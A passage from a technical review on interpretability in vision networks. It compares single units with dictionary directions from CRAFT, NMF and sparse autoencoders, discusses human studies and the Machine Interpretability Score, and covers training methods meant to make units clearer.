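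CRAFT uses far fewer directions than there are units, so its solution cannot be the units themselves. Fel and colleagues note that the factorisation is still generally not unique, and that the usual algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local minimum.

If people can't make sense of a direction, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that direction is strongest and factorises them again in an earlier layer. In a test of this method, 73 volunteers looked for the odd one out among five crops from the same class, one of which came from a different direction. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Volunteers without a background in machine learning were right 61% of the time for the original directions and 67% for the finer ones. Experts scored 70% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. People can evidently recognise what such crops have in common, but the experiment did not compare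 directions with single units.

### Sparse autoencoders and negative weights

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by training a small network to reproduce the layer's activations x. In a common version, it calculates:

```
f_i   = max(0, e_i · x + c_i)          strength of feature i
x̂     = b + Σ f_i · d_i                reconstruction
loss  = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i             d_i has length 1
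```

The first part of the loss rewards accuracy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given image. There are usually several times as many features as units. TopK autoencoders, a widely used variant, drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

The penalty also distorts the features that remain. If a single feature has a true strength of 5, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns it a strength of 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, that is 4, and the autoencoder would leave out any feature with a true strength below 1. The description therefore loses weak activations first, even though they may make up much of what a unit passes on.

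Negative weights cause a different problem. ReLU outputs are never below 0, but an autoencoder can learn a direction such as (1, −1). The layer can't produce this pattern alone, because unit 2 would have to be negative. The direction can only adjust activations that other directions contribute to, so it is hard to say what an image of it should look like. NMF avoids this problem by allowing only non-negative weights.

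However, negative weights are awkward only in the pattern itself. To read out the cat in the example above, we can calculate (unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3) / 2, which gives 2, 0, 0 and 1 for the four photographs, as in Z. The subtraction removes the interference from cars and teapots. An autoencoder has separate weights for reading a feature (e) and for reconstructing the layer from it (d), and only negative values in d describe states that the layer can't be in.

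### Directions in an early layer and in visual cortex

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with directions, which are combinations of units. They scored each unit and direction automatically, using another network to measure how similar the five images that activated it most were. To find the directions, they used the k-means algorithm to group images with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction.

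These directions scored higher than the units and higher than directions from NMF and from a sparse autoencoder. The gain appeared among both high-scoring and low-scoring units. Klindt and colleagues then added the activations of two units at a time. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two units, but a good fraction scored higher. Units that were already clear had the least to gain.

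The same method gave similar results in visual cortex. Klindt and colleagues applied it to recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, and from 159 neurons in an area that responds to faces. In brain scans of eight people, the directions carried over between people and between sessions better than single points in the scans did.

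Klindt and colleagues found the same gap between units and directions in an untrained network, so the gap alone is not enough to conclude that networks and brains both store features in superposition. Training changed which similarities mattered, from colour towards the object's class.

The method may explain part of this result. Images near the centre of a group have similar activations across all 256 units, while the images that activate a single unit most strongly need to have similar activations only in that unit. Even random filters respond similarly to similar photographs, so such groups will tend to look uniform. The score also only roughly approximates people's judgments. It matched their choices moderately well in early layers and less well in later ones, which is why the study was limited to an early layer.

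### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. It used data from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions where the layer responded strongly because most positions show background and produce little activation. Gorton examined each feature at ten levels of activation to avoid being misled by the strongest examples.

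The curve detectors in layer mixed3b were a good test because researchers already knew a lot about them. Single units cover many orientations but leave gaps. When Gorton showed the network artificial curves, some of the autoencoder's features matched the known units and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The layer therefore contains information about these curves that nobody would find by studying its units one by one.

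The autoencoders also split some mixed units. One unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when one side is fur. It contributed to a general boundary detector and a separate detector of boundaries with fur. Another unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. It contributed mainly to three features, one for each orientation and one for both.

Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty λ. The feature for both curves became weaker, and the two for single curves became stronger. We would expect this if photographs usually contain only one of the curves at a given place, because describing one curve with a double-curve feature plus a correction incurs a larger penalty than using a single feature. But it also means that the features a unit appears to consist of depend partly on λ, which the researcher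 chooses.

Gorton presents these results as examples, without a systematic test or human participants. Gorton also limited the autoencoders for mixed3b to one of the layer's branches, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches, so these autoencoders probably missed some. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, with up to about 80% of their weight in the branch that Gorton studied.

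### Units and directions tested on people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a study they revised in March 2026, made the comparison with human participants. They used 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, and derived one direction from each unit:

1. Find the 300 validation images that activate the unit most.
2. Use CRAFT to factorise the whole layer's activations on these images into ten directions.
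3. Keep the direction that is strongest in the largest number of the 300 images.
4. Rank images by this direction and build trials from them, just as for the unit.

Each participant took the standard two-choice test on either units or directions. The researchers recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks for attention and understanding.

In the first experiment, the contrasting reference images were those that activated the unit or direction least. People could use the shortcut described in the previous section and rule out the wrong photograph by its category. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. When they found too few, they broadened the categories, up to four times.

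| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Single units | Directions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | weakest | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet-50 | weak, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | weak, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

People did better with directions in all three experiments. Based on the published confidence intervals, each gain has a margin of error of about 2 points. If we correct the second experiment's scores for guessing, people knew the answer in 52% of trials with units and 70% of trials with directions.

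Matching the categories increased the gain on ResNet-50 by 4.2 points, with a margin of about 3. The shortcut had probably helped people more with units than with directions, hiding part of the difference. Some of the shortcut remains, because a broader category, reached after several steps, can still leave a visible difference between the two sets. Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and judged the matching only partly successful. The control with uninformative references, in which people scored 60% on ResNet-50, covered only units, so nobody can yet subtract the equivalent score for directions.

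The clearer directions were no less important to the network than the single units. Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each unit and direction by multiplying its activation by the gradient. They found no significant difference in ResNet-50, and in VGG16 the directions mattered slightly more.

### Depth and the comparison between networks

The table gives the correlation between a score and the depth of the layer, in the two experiments with matched categories:

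| Network | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| VGG16 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth, because only the correlations for directions remain significant after correction for multiple tests. This is the most likely interpretation, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because one correlation can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. A direct comparison that treats the correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.34 for VGG16.

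If the advantage does grow, superposition is one possible explanation, because late layers may have to represent more features. Another is that late layers respond to whole categories of object, so directions there may be closer to categories that people already know. Imperfect matching of the images would then help participants more in late layers than in early ones.

People did about equally well on the two networks with units, but with directions they scored higher on ResNet-50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%). The p-value for this difference was 0.016 in a one-sided test, or about 0.03 in a two-sided one. ResNet-50 is also more accurate on ImageNet, at 76% compared with 72% for VGG16.

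Colin and colleagues attribute the change to greater superposition in ResNet-50. As evidence, they measure how closely a direction lines up with a single unit, using the locality index from the previous section but applying it to units instead of pixels. The index is 1 if a direction consists of one unit and 0 if all units contribute equally. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

Both values are fairly low. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over 195 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over 166 units would score 0.45. The difference between the networks is reliable but small.

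The method may also account for part of the spread. CRAFT averages each feature map over the whole image, and after ReLU a channel's average is above 0 if the channel responds anywhere. Most photographs will therefore activate a large share of the channels to some degree, and NMF has to include this background in its directions. A network with more active feature maps would score lower even if it stored no more features. Two networks are too few to check whether the index predicts how much people gain from directions.

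### What the gain says about superposition

The experiments show that people sometimes understand a combination of units more easily than a single unit, so a low score for one unit is weak evidence that people can't understand what its layer represents.

It is harder to say why the directions are clearer. The method starts with the 300 images that activate a unit most, sorts them by ten patterns of activity and builds the trials around the most common pattern. Suppose that the unit responds to cats and cars because of superposition. NMF may then find a direction for each, and a set of references that shows only cats will be easier to match than one that shows both. But the same would happen in three other situations:

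- The layer has enough units for all its features but stores them in directions that don't line up with the units, as after a rotation.
- The unit has one meaning that branched, as Cammarata suggests, and the direction isolates the largest branch.
- The unit responds to a single broad pattern, such as rounded shapes, and the direction picks out a narrower group, such as balls.

The third possibility should be tested separately, because sorting alone can make images easier to match. Researchers could apply the same four steps to random mixtures of units, or to 300 photographs drawn at random. If directions from the random photographs were as clear as those from real units, sorting would explain the gain. If they were less clear, the directions from real units would be more likely to reflect something about those units.

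The selection in step 3 also limits the claim. Colin and colleagues considered choosing a direction at random, but some of the ten probably capture only noise. They also considered choosing the direction most important for the network's decisions, but that would have been unfair to the units, which nobody had selected for importance. Taking the most common direction is a reasonable compromise, but the result shows only that a clear direction exists near a typical unit. It doesn't show that a typical direction in a dictionary is clear.

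One clear direction also does not explain the whole unit. The most common of the ten directions may be the strongest in as few as 30 of the 300 images, so a person could recognise it perfectly and still be unable to say why the unit responds to the other 270. Testing the remaining directions would show how much of the unit's behaviour people can explain this way.

Ten directions are also too few to show whether a layer with hundreds of units stores more features than it has units. Colin and colleagues recommend factorising the activations of the full layer next, which would come closer to answering this question.

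Responding equally often to two patterns barely lowers a unit's score on the two-choice test, so the modest size of the gain isn't evidence against superposition either. A gain of four to nine points could come from many mixed units whose parts are easy to recognise, or from a few that are very confusing.

### Whether the same directions come back

In the small example at the start of this section, two different dictionaries reproduced the table exactly. If this can also happen with real activations, people may find a direction perfectly clear even though another run of the same program would not have produced it.

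Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by training dictionaries four times with different random seeds. They paired up the directions from two runs as well as possible and calculated the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives their results for DINOv2, a vision transformer:

| Method | Variation reproduced | Similarity between runs |
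|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Autoencoders reproduced the activations much better than the two relatives of NMF, but their directions changed far more from run to run. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a similarity of about 0.5 to mean that half of the directions return in another run and half are new. But the similarity is an average, so it would be the same if every direction returned half changed.

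The last row is their proposed solution. It keeps each direction close to a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 k-means centres. It also did well on convolutional networks in a test of whether the dictionary contains the directions that the final layer uses for its classes. With the largest dictionaries, the best match averaged 0.62 for ResNet-50 and 0.56 for ConvNeXt, compared with 0.31 and 0.17 for a TopK autoencoder. This test may favour the method, because the weights for a class often point towards the average activation of its images.

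Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler reason for the high similarity between runs. Every archetypal run starts from the same k-means centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 with images of rabbits, measuring the distance between runs, where 0 means identical:

| Dictionary | Start | Distance between runs |
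|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | shared centres | 0.243 |
| TopK autoencoder | shared centres | 0.068 |

An ordinary autoencoder given the same start was more stable than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung gave both methods random starts on a language model, the archetypal runs converged more slowly. They tested only one class of image and one set of training options, so the archetypal constraint might help elsewhere. But agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have disagreed, so a shared start makes an analysis easier to repeat but doesn't make its features more likely to be real.

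Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame part of the instability on the encoder, which estimates all the feature strengths in a single step. Their method instead searches for the best strengths for each image, then corrects the shrinkage caused by the penalty. On artificial data with a known dictionary, it recovered nearly all the true directions, even where autoencoders failed. Methods whose runs agreed more also tended to be more accurate (the correlation was 0.90 for the directions). On two vision transformers and two language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six kinds of autoencoder. They caution that agreement between runs doesn't by itself prove that a dictionary is correct.

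What counts as the same feature is also uncertain. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), another study of DINOv2, recommends comparing matched features by their effect on the network's output as well as by the similarity of their directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoder features that don't reappear in another run have little effect individually, but together reflect structure that does reappear. For example, two runs might find the same plane in the space of activations but divide it into directions at different angles. People could then find both sets of directions easy to understand, even though neither is the correct one.

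These studies are mostly about autoencoders on transformers, so they don't show how stable Colin and colleagues' directions are. Methods related to NMF did well on DINOv2, and Colin and colleagues chose NMF partly for its stability. Running the factorisation several times for each unit would show whether the same direction is selected each time, and whether people do equally well when the direction changes.

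Even in a stable dictionary, the directions depend on the dictionary's size. In CLIP's image transformer, Choi and colleagues found one direction for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 directions, but six related ones in a dictionary of 12,288, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. People might recognise the single direction more easily in a test with varied photographs, while the six would better show which part of the dog matters. Interpretability scores for directions are therefore hard to compare unless the dictionaries divide the layer about equally finely.

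## Scoring units without people and training for clearer ones

GoogLeNet has about 7,000 convolutional channels, so collecting 30 answers for each would total about 210,000. In their 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues paid workers about $2.79 for a session of 40 trials. At that rate, the answers would cost about $15,000. The cost would rise to about $25,000 if the checks rejected as many workers as in the nine-network study and those workers were still paid. That study cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. Comparing hundreds of networks, or following one network through training, therefore requires a substitute for people.

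### A fixed rule in place of a participant

The substitute that Zimmermann and colleagues developed is the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), for which a program takes the two-choice test. The program compares images using DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look. DreamSim passes both pictures through several vision networks, which its developers adjusted to match people's judgements, and calculates the cosine similarity of the results. For each unit, the program then calculates:

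```
D(query) = average similarity to the nine strong references
           − average similarity to the nine weak references

p        = sigmoid( (D(strong query) − D(weak query)) / 0.16 )

MIS      = average of p over 20 trials

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Suppose food activates a unit strongly and cats activate it weakly, and DreamSim gives 0.5 for two pictures of the same kind and 0.2 otherwise. A bowl of soup then has D = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a kitten has D = −0.3. The difference is 0.6, which gives p = 0.98.

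Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one number, 0.16, to human answers, using 5% of the units that people had tested. Their published formula multiplies by 0.16, but then no score could exceed 0.65, so they presumably meant to divide by it. Scoring all the units of one network takes less than an hour on average on a single graphics processor.

### Agreement with human scores

Across individual units, the correlation between MIS and the human scores was 0.80. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers give a noisy estimate of a unit's score. With LPIPS, an older similarity measure based on AlexNet, the correlation was only about 0.5.

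Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 when they compared averages instead of single units. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the averages came from 14 versions of the human test, some harder than others. All nine networks scored about 80% on the easy version, so most of the spread must come from differences in difficulty. LPIPS also reached a correlation of at least 0.95 on these averages, despite being much worse at predicting single units.

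Predicting human results in advance is a better test of the score. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated MIS for units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, and chose the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each network. MIS averaged 0.99 for the highest units, and 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50 for the lowest. They then tested these units on 236 people. The human scores were close to the predictions, and randomly chosen units scored between the two groups. MIS therefore works well as a replacement for the easy two-choice test.

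### A simpler index based on five images

A year earlier, Klindt and colleagues had proposed the index they used to compare units with directions. It is the average LPIPS similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. To validate it, they used LPIPS to complete the human test and compared the results with people's answers. Agreement reached a modest 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

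Klindt and colleagues' index, MIS, averages the program's probabilities instead of counting its correct choices. The share of correct choices was often at or near 100%, so it could not separate good units from very good ones. With MIS, a correct choice with p = 0.6 counts for less than one with p = 0.98.

The simpler index has the advantage of ignoring weakly activating images, but this also means it can't show whether a unit is selective. If a unit distinguishes two breeds of dog, the five images that activate it most will look alike, but so will the images it doesn't respond to.

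### The shortcut inside the formula

Like the human test, the formula for MIS rewards ruling out the wrong photograph, which is easiest to see after rearranging it:

```
D(strong query) − D(weak query)  =  recognising + ruling out

recognising  =  similarity of strong query to strong references
                − similarity of weak query to strong references

ruling out   =  similarity of weak query to weak references
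                − similarity of strong query to weak references
```

The two parts count equally. With the invented similarities from above, four kinds of unit would score:

| Strong references | Weak references | Recognising | Ruling out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | cats | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| food | nothing in common | 0.30 | 0 | 0.87 |
| nothing in common | cats | 0 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
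| half food, half cars | nothing in common | 0.15 | 0 | 0.72 |

The second unit is a clear food detector. The third has the same score, but the images it responds to most have nothing in common. Validation against human answers can't reveal this problem, because people use the shortcut too. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, the shortcut added 10 points on ResNet-50 but less than 4 on a transformer. Differences of a few points in MIS between networks are therefore hard to interpret. Reporting the two parts separately would be an easy improvement and would require no new human data.

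The last row shows a different weakness of the program, which gives mixed units lower scores because it averages over all nine references. A person can match a bowl of soup to the food among the references and ignore the cars. Penalizing mixed units may be desirable in a measure of clarity, but it isn't what the human test measures.

MIS also depends on how similar whole images look, which is only loosely related to whether people can understand a unit. A unit that responds to anything pointing left may get a low score because its exemplars share few objects or colours, although a person who notices the direction could easily predict its responses. Like the human test, MIS can't show which part of an image causes the response.

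*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically scores how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and, separately, whether they contain several distinct meanings. It also measures how redundant a set of units is.

### What the score found in 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that a human study of this size would cost over a billion dollars. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. These averages include all units outside the first and last layers, so GoogLeNet's lead can't come from sampling only the ends of its blocks, as it might have in the earlier human study.

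The clearest units are about equally clear in every network, with 95th percentile scores of about 0.95. Networks differ mainly in how many very unclear units they have. In those with the widest spread of scores, a separate group of units scores just above 0.5, which is close to chance. The four networks with the widest spread are all ResMLP or GMixer models, which aren't convolutional, so such a large group of unclear units may not be typical of convolutional networks. Colin and colleagues link the unclear units to superposition, but a low score could equally mean that a unit responds to a single pattern that DreamSim doesn't register.

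Units in convolutional layers scored slightly higher than units in normalisation layers. Scores fell over the first fifth of a network's depth, then rose steadily before dropping again in the last tenth. Wider layers had higher scores, as we would expect if extra units reduce the need for superposition.

The published correlations make the effects of depth and width look stronger than they are, because Zimmermann and colleagues first averaged many layers into groups. The table gives their results for convolutional and linear layers:

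| | Correlation between group averages | Correlation between single layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Width | 0.94 | 0.26 |

Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so a weak trend can look almost perfect. Across individual layers, width accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Wider layers also tend to be deeper, so some of that 7% may be due to depth. The weak relationship with depth agrees with the human results.

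Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many random filters respond to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple, weakly useful detectors, such as one for blue, which makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with detectors of more complex patterns. They present this as a hypothesis, supported by the images that most strongly activate some of the units whose scores dropped most.

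The benefit of sparse autoencoders depended on how clear the original layer's units were. In one GoogLeNet layer, units already averaged 0.912, and the autoencoders' features were about as clear. In a ResNet-50 layer, units averaged 0.854, and an autoencoder with ten times as many features reached 0.922. This may explain why some studies find large gains from directions and others find hardly any.

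### Training each filter to detect one part

Researchers can also change the training so that more units are clear, instead of searching a finished network for clear ones. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a second training objective, called a filter loss, to the top convolutional layers. This loss pushes each filter to respond to one part of one category of object, such as a cat's head, and to stay inactive on all other categories. The method doesn't require labels for the parts.

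The loss compares a filter's feature map with a set of templates. There is one template for each position, describing a single compact response there, and a negative template for images that should produce no response. On a map 14 entries wide, a template has these values, divided by a constant:

```
steps from centre    0     1     2     3     4      5      6     7 or more
template             1   0.71  0.43  0.14  −0.14  −0.43  −0.71     −1
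```

For each image, the network centres the template on the filter's strongest response. Suppose a filter gives 10 at a cat's head, where the template is 1, and 6 at a paw seven steps away, where it is −1. The match is 10 · 1 + 6 · (−1) = 4, compared with 10 if only the head had activated the filter, so training reduces the response to the paw. The network also multiplies the map by the template and removes negative values, so the paw has no effect on later layers even before training weakens that response. During training, the filter's category is whichever one activates it most. For images of other categories, the loss uses the negative template, which is negative everywhere, so any response lowers the match.

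Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet and three VGG networks, using photographs of animals. They measured how often a filter's response overlapped with the body part it matched best, requiring an IoU above 0.2 where Network Dissection had required 0.04. The table gives their results on one dataset, with the ordinary network first:

| Task | Network | Overlap with a part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
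| One animal against the rest | AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| | VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.8% → 94.2% |
| | VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.7% → 95.5% |
| | VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.7% → 95.4% |
| Six animals | VGG-M | 0.502 → 0.734 | 81.9% → 88.0% |
| | VGG-S | 0.435 → 0.601 | 78.2% → 86.1% |
| | VGG-16 | 0.723 → 0.897 | 89.7% → 91.6% |

The filters also became more consistent in where they responded. On another set of animal photographs, the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the head varied by 14.4% of the image diagonal in the ordinary VGG-16 and 8.5% in the modified one. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is about 46 and 27 pixels.

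These are large improvements, but both measures favour the method because they reward the same thing as its loss, which is compact responses at one place. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the overlap after the template had removed distant responses, so part of the gain comes from the template. They did not test whether people could predict the filters' responses better. Many of the filters responded to animals' heads, so a layer could score well while detecting little else.

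The assumption that a good unit detects one part of one category also limits the method. It discourages textures and parts that several categories share, such as wheels. Zhang and colleagues leave both to future work. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so at least 488 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have no filter of their own, and results for six animals can't show how much harm that would do.

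### Looser constraints and splitting units afterwards

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), interpretable compositional networks let a filter represent an irregular region without a fixed shape. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes another approach that assigns each filter to one or a few classes.

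In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) train each layer with its own objective instead of sending an error signal back through the whole network. Their method assigns different classes to different units and makes the units for each class differ from one another. Applied to CLIP's representations, it produced single-meaning units that became more abstract with depth, including some that respond to the surroundings regardless of the object in the foreground. Networks trained from scratch this way were the most accurate of their type, but that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy they lose relative to ordinary training.

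It is also possible to leave the training alone and split mixed units afterwards. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this in four steps:

1. Find the places in a set of images where the unit responds most strongly.
2. For each place, multiply the activation of every unit in the previous layer by its weight. This gives each unit's contribution to the response.
3. Group the places with similar contributions.
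4. Replace the unit with one subunit per group. Each weight goes to the group or groups that rely on it most, or is divided equally if none stands out.

The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits' values add up to exactly the original value and the network's output doesn't change. An earlier method from 2025 did this for convolutional channels, but Bağcı and colleagues note that it needed labels and left a remainder that people could not interpret.

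The method could help settle the dispute over unit 4e:55. It should split the unit if cats and cars activate it through different earlier channels, and leave it whole if they activate it through the same ones. However, splitting a unit explains only its inputs, since the next layer still receives the sum of the parts.

### When a score becomes the target

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to have a high MIS. This would require an approximation of the MIS with a usable gradient, because small changes to a unit can abruptly change which images activate it most strongly. They also warn that such training could produce networks that score well but make decisions people still can't follow. Mistaking these networks for transparent ones could be dangerous.

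Given how the score is defined, this could happen in at least two ways. A network could raise its average by keeping the simple colour detectors it learns in the first epoch. It could also make the weakly activating images look alike, which is enough for a score of 0.87 in the example above. Both would be hard to notice from the score alone, though a measure of redundancy might reveal a layer full of colour detectors.

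A more serious problem is that MIS, like the easy human test, uses only the most extreme images for each unit. Training could make these images uniform and leave the unit's other responses as mixed as before. It could also move the mixing into layers or combinations of units that the score doesn't cover. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that units' visualizations became misleading, with little or no loss of accuracy, which shows that a unit's visualizations can be separated from how it otherwise responds.

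The best protection is to evaluate the network with tests not used in training. For MIS, these could be human predictions for images from the middle of the activation range, or the occlusion test, which depends on what causes a response. If the score rose during training but people did no better on either test, the network would have learned to raise its score without becoming easier to understand.

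### Whether clearer units cost accuracy

Across the 835 networks, more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study found no such relationship for exemplars, but it included only nine networks, so a correlation weaker than about ±0.67 would not have been statistically significant. The two results are therefore compatible.

The trend doesn't mean that every gain in accuracy costs clarity. This table gives some of the networks that offered the best combinations of the two:

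| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small (transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 (convolution and attention) | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The version of ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet but scores only 0.007 lower. The score drops more over the next 7 points of accuracy, but the last two networks also have different architectures. Many recent networks use layer normalisation, and units in those layers score lower than units in convolutional layers, so part of the overall trend may come from the choice of layers.

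Experiments that change the training are better evidence, but their results conflict. Zhang and colleagues' filter loss reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points when the network had to recognise one animal, but raised it by 1.9 to 8 points when it had to distinguish six. The researchers suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which could account for some of the gain. Leavitt and Morcos, by contrast, improved accuracy by making units less selective for single classes.

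*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes conflicting results and calls the question unsettled. In one line of work on small networks, adding units to each layer reduced mixing but required more computation. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) reports clearer weights with almost no loss of accuracy on handwritten digits (92.49% compared with 92.50%). But that network had a single layer and no hidden units, so it had no intermediate features to make clearer.

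How much accuracy a network loses when trained for clearer units probably depends on which responses the training discourages. If each unit may respond to only one class, the network loses features that classes share, which could reduce accuracy considerably when there are 1,000 classes. Discouraging units only from responding to unrelated things should do less harm to accuracy if the layer has enough units. To measure the loss, researchers could train one architecture repeatedly, giving clarity more weight each time, and evaluate the units both with the score and by testing whether people understand them. Repeating this at several layer widths would show whether additional units reduce the loss of accuracy.
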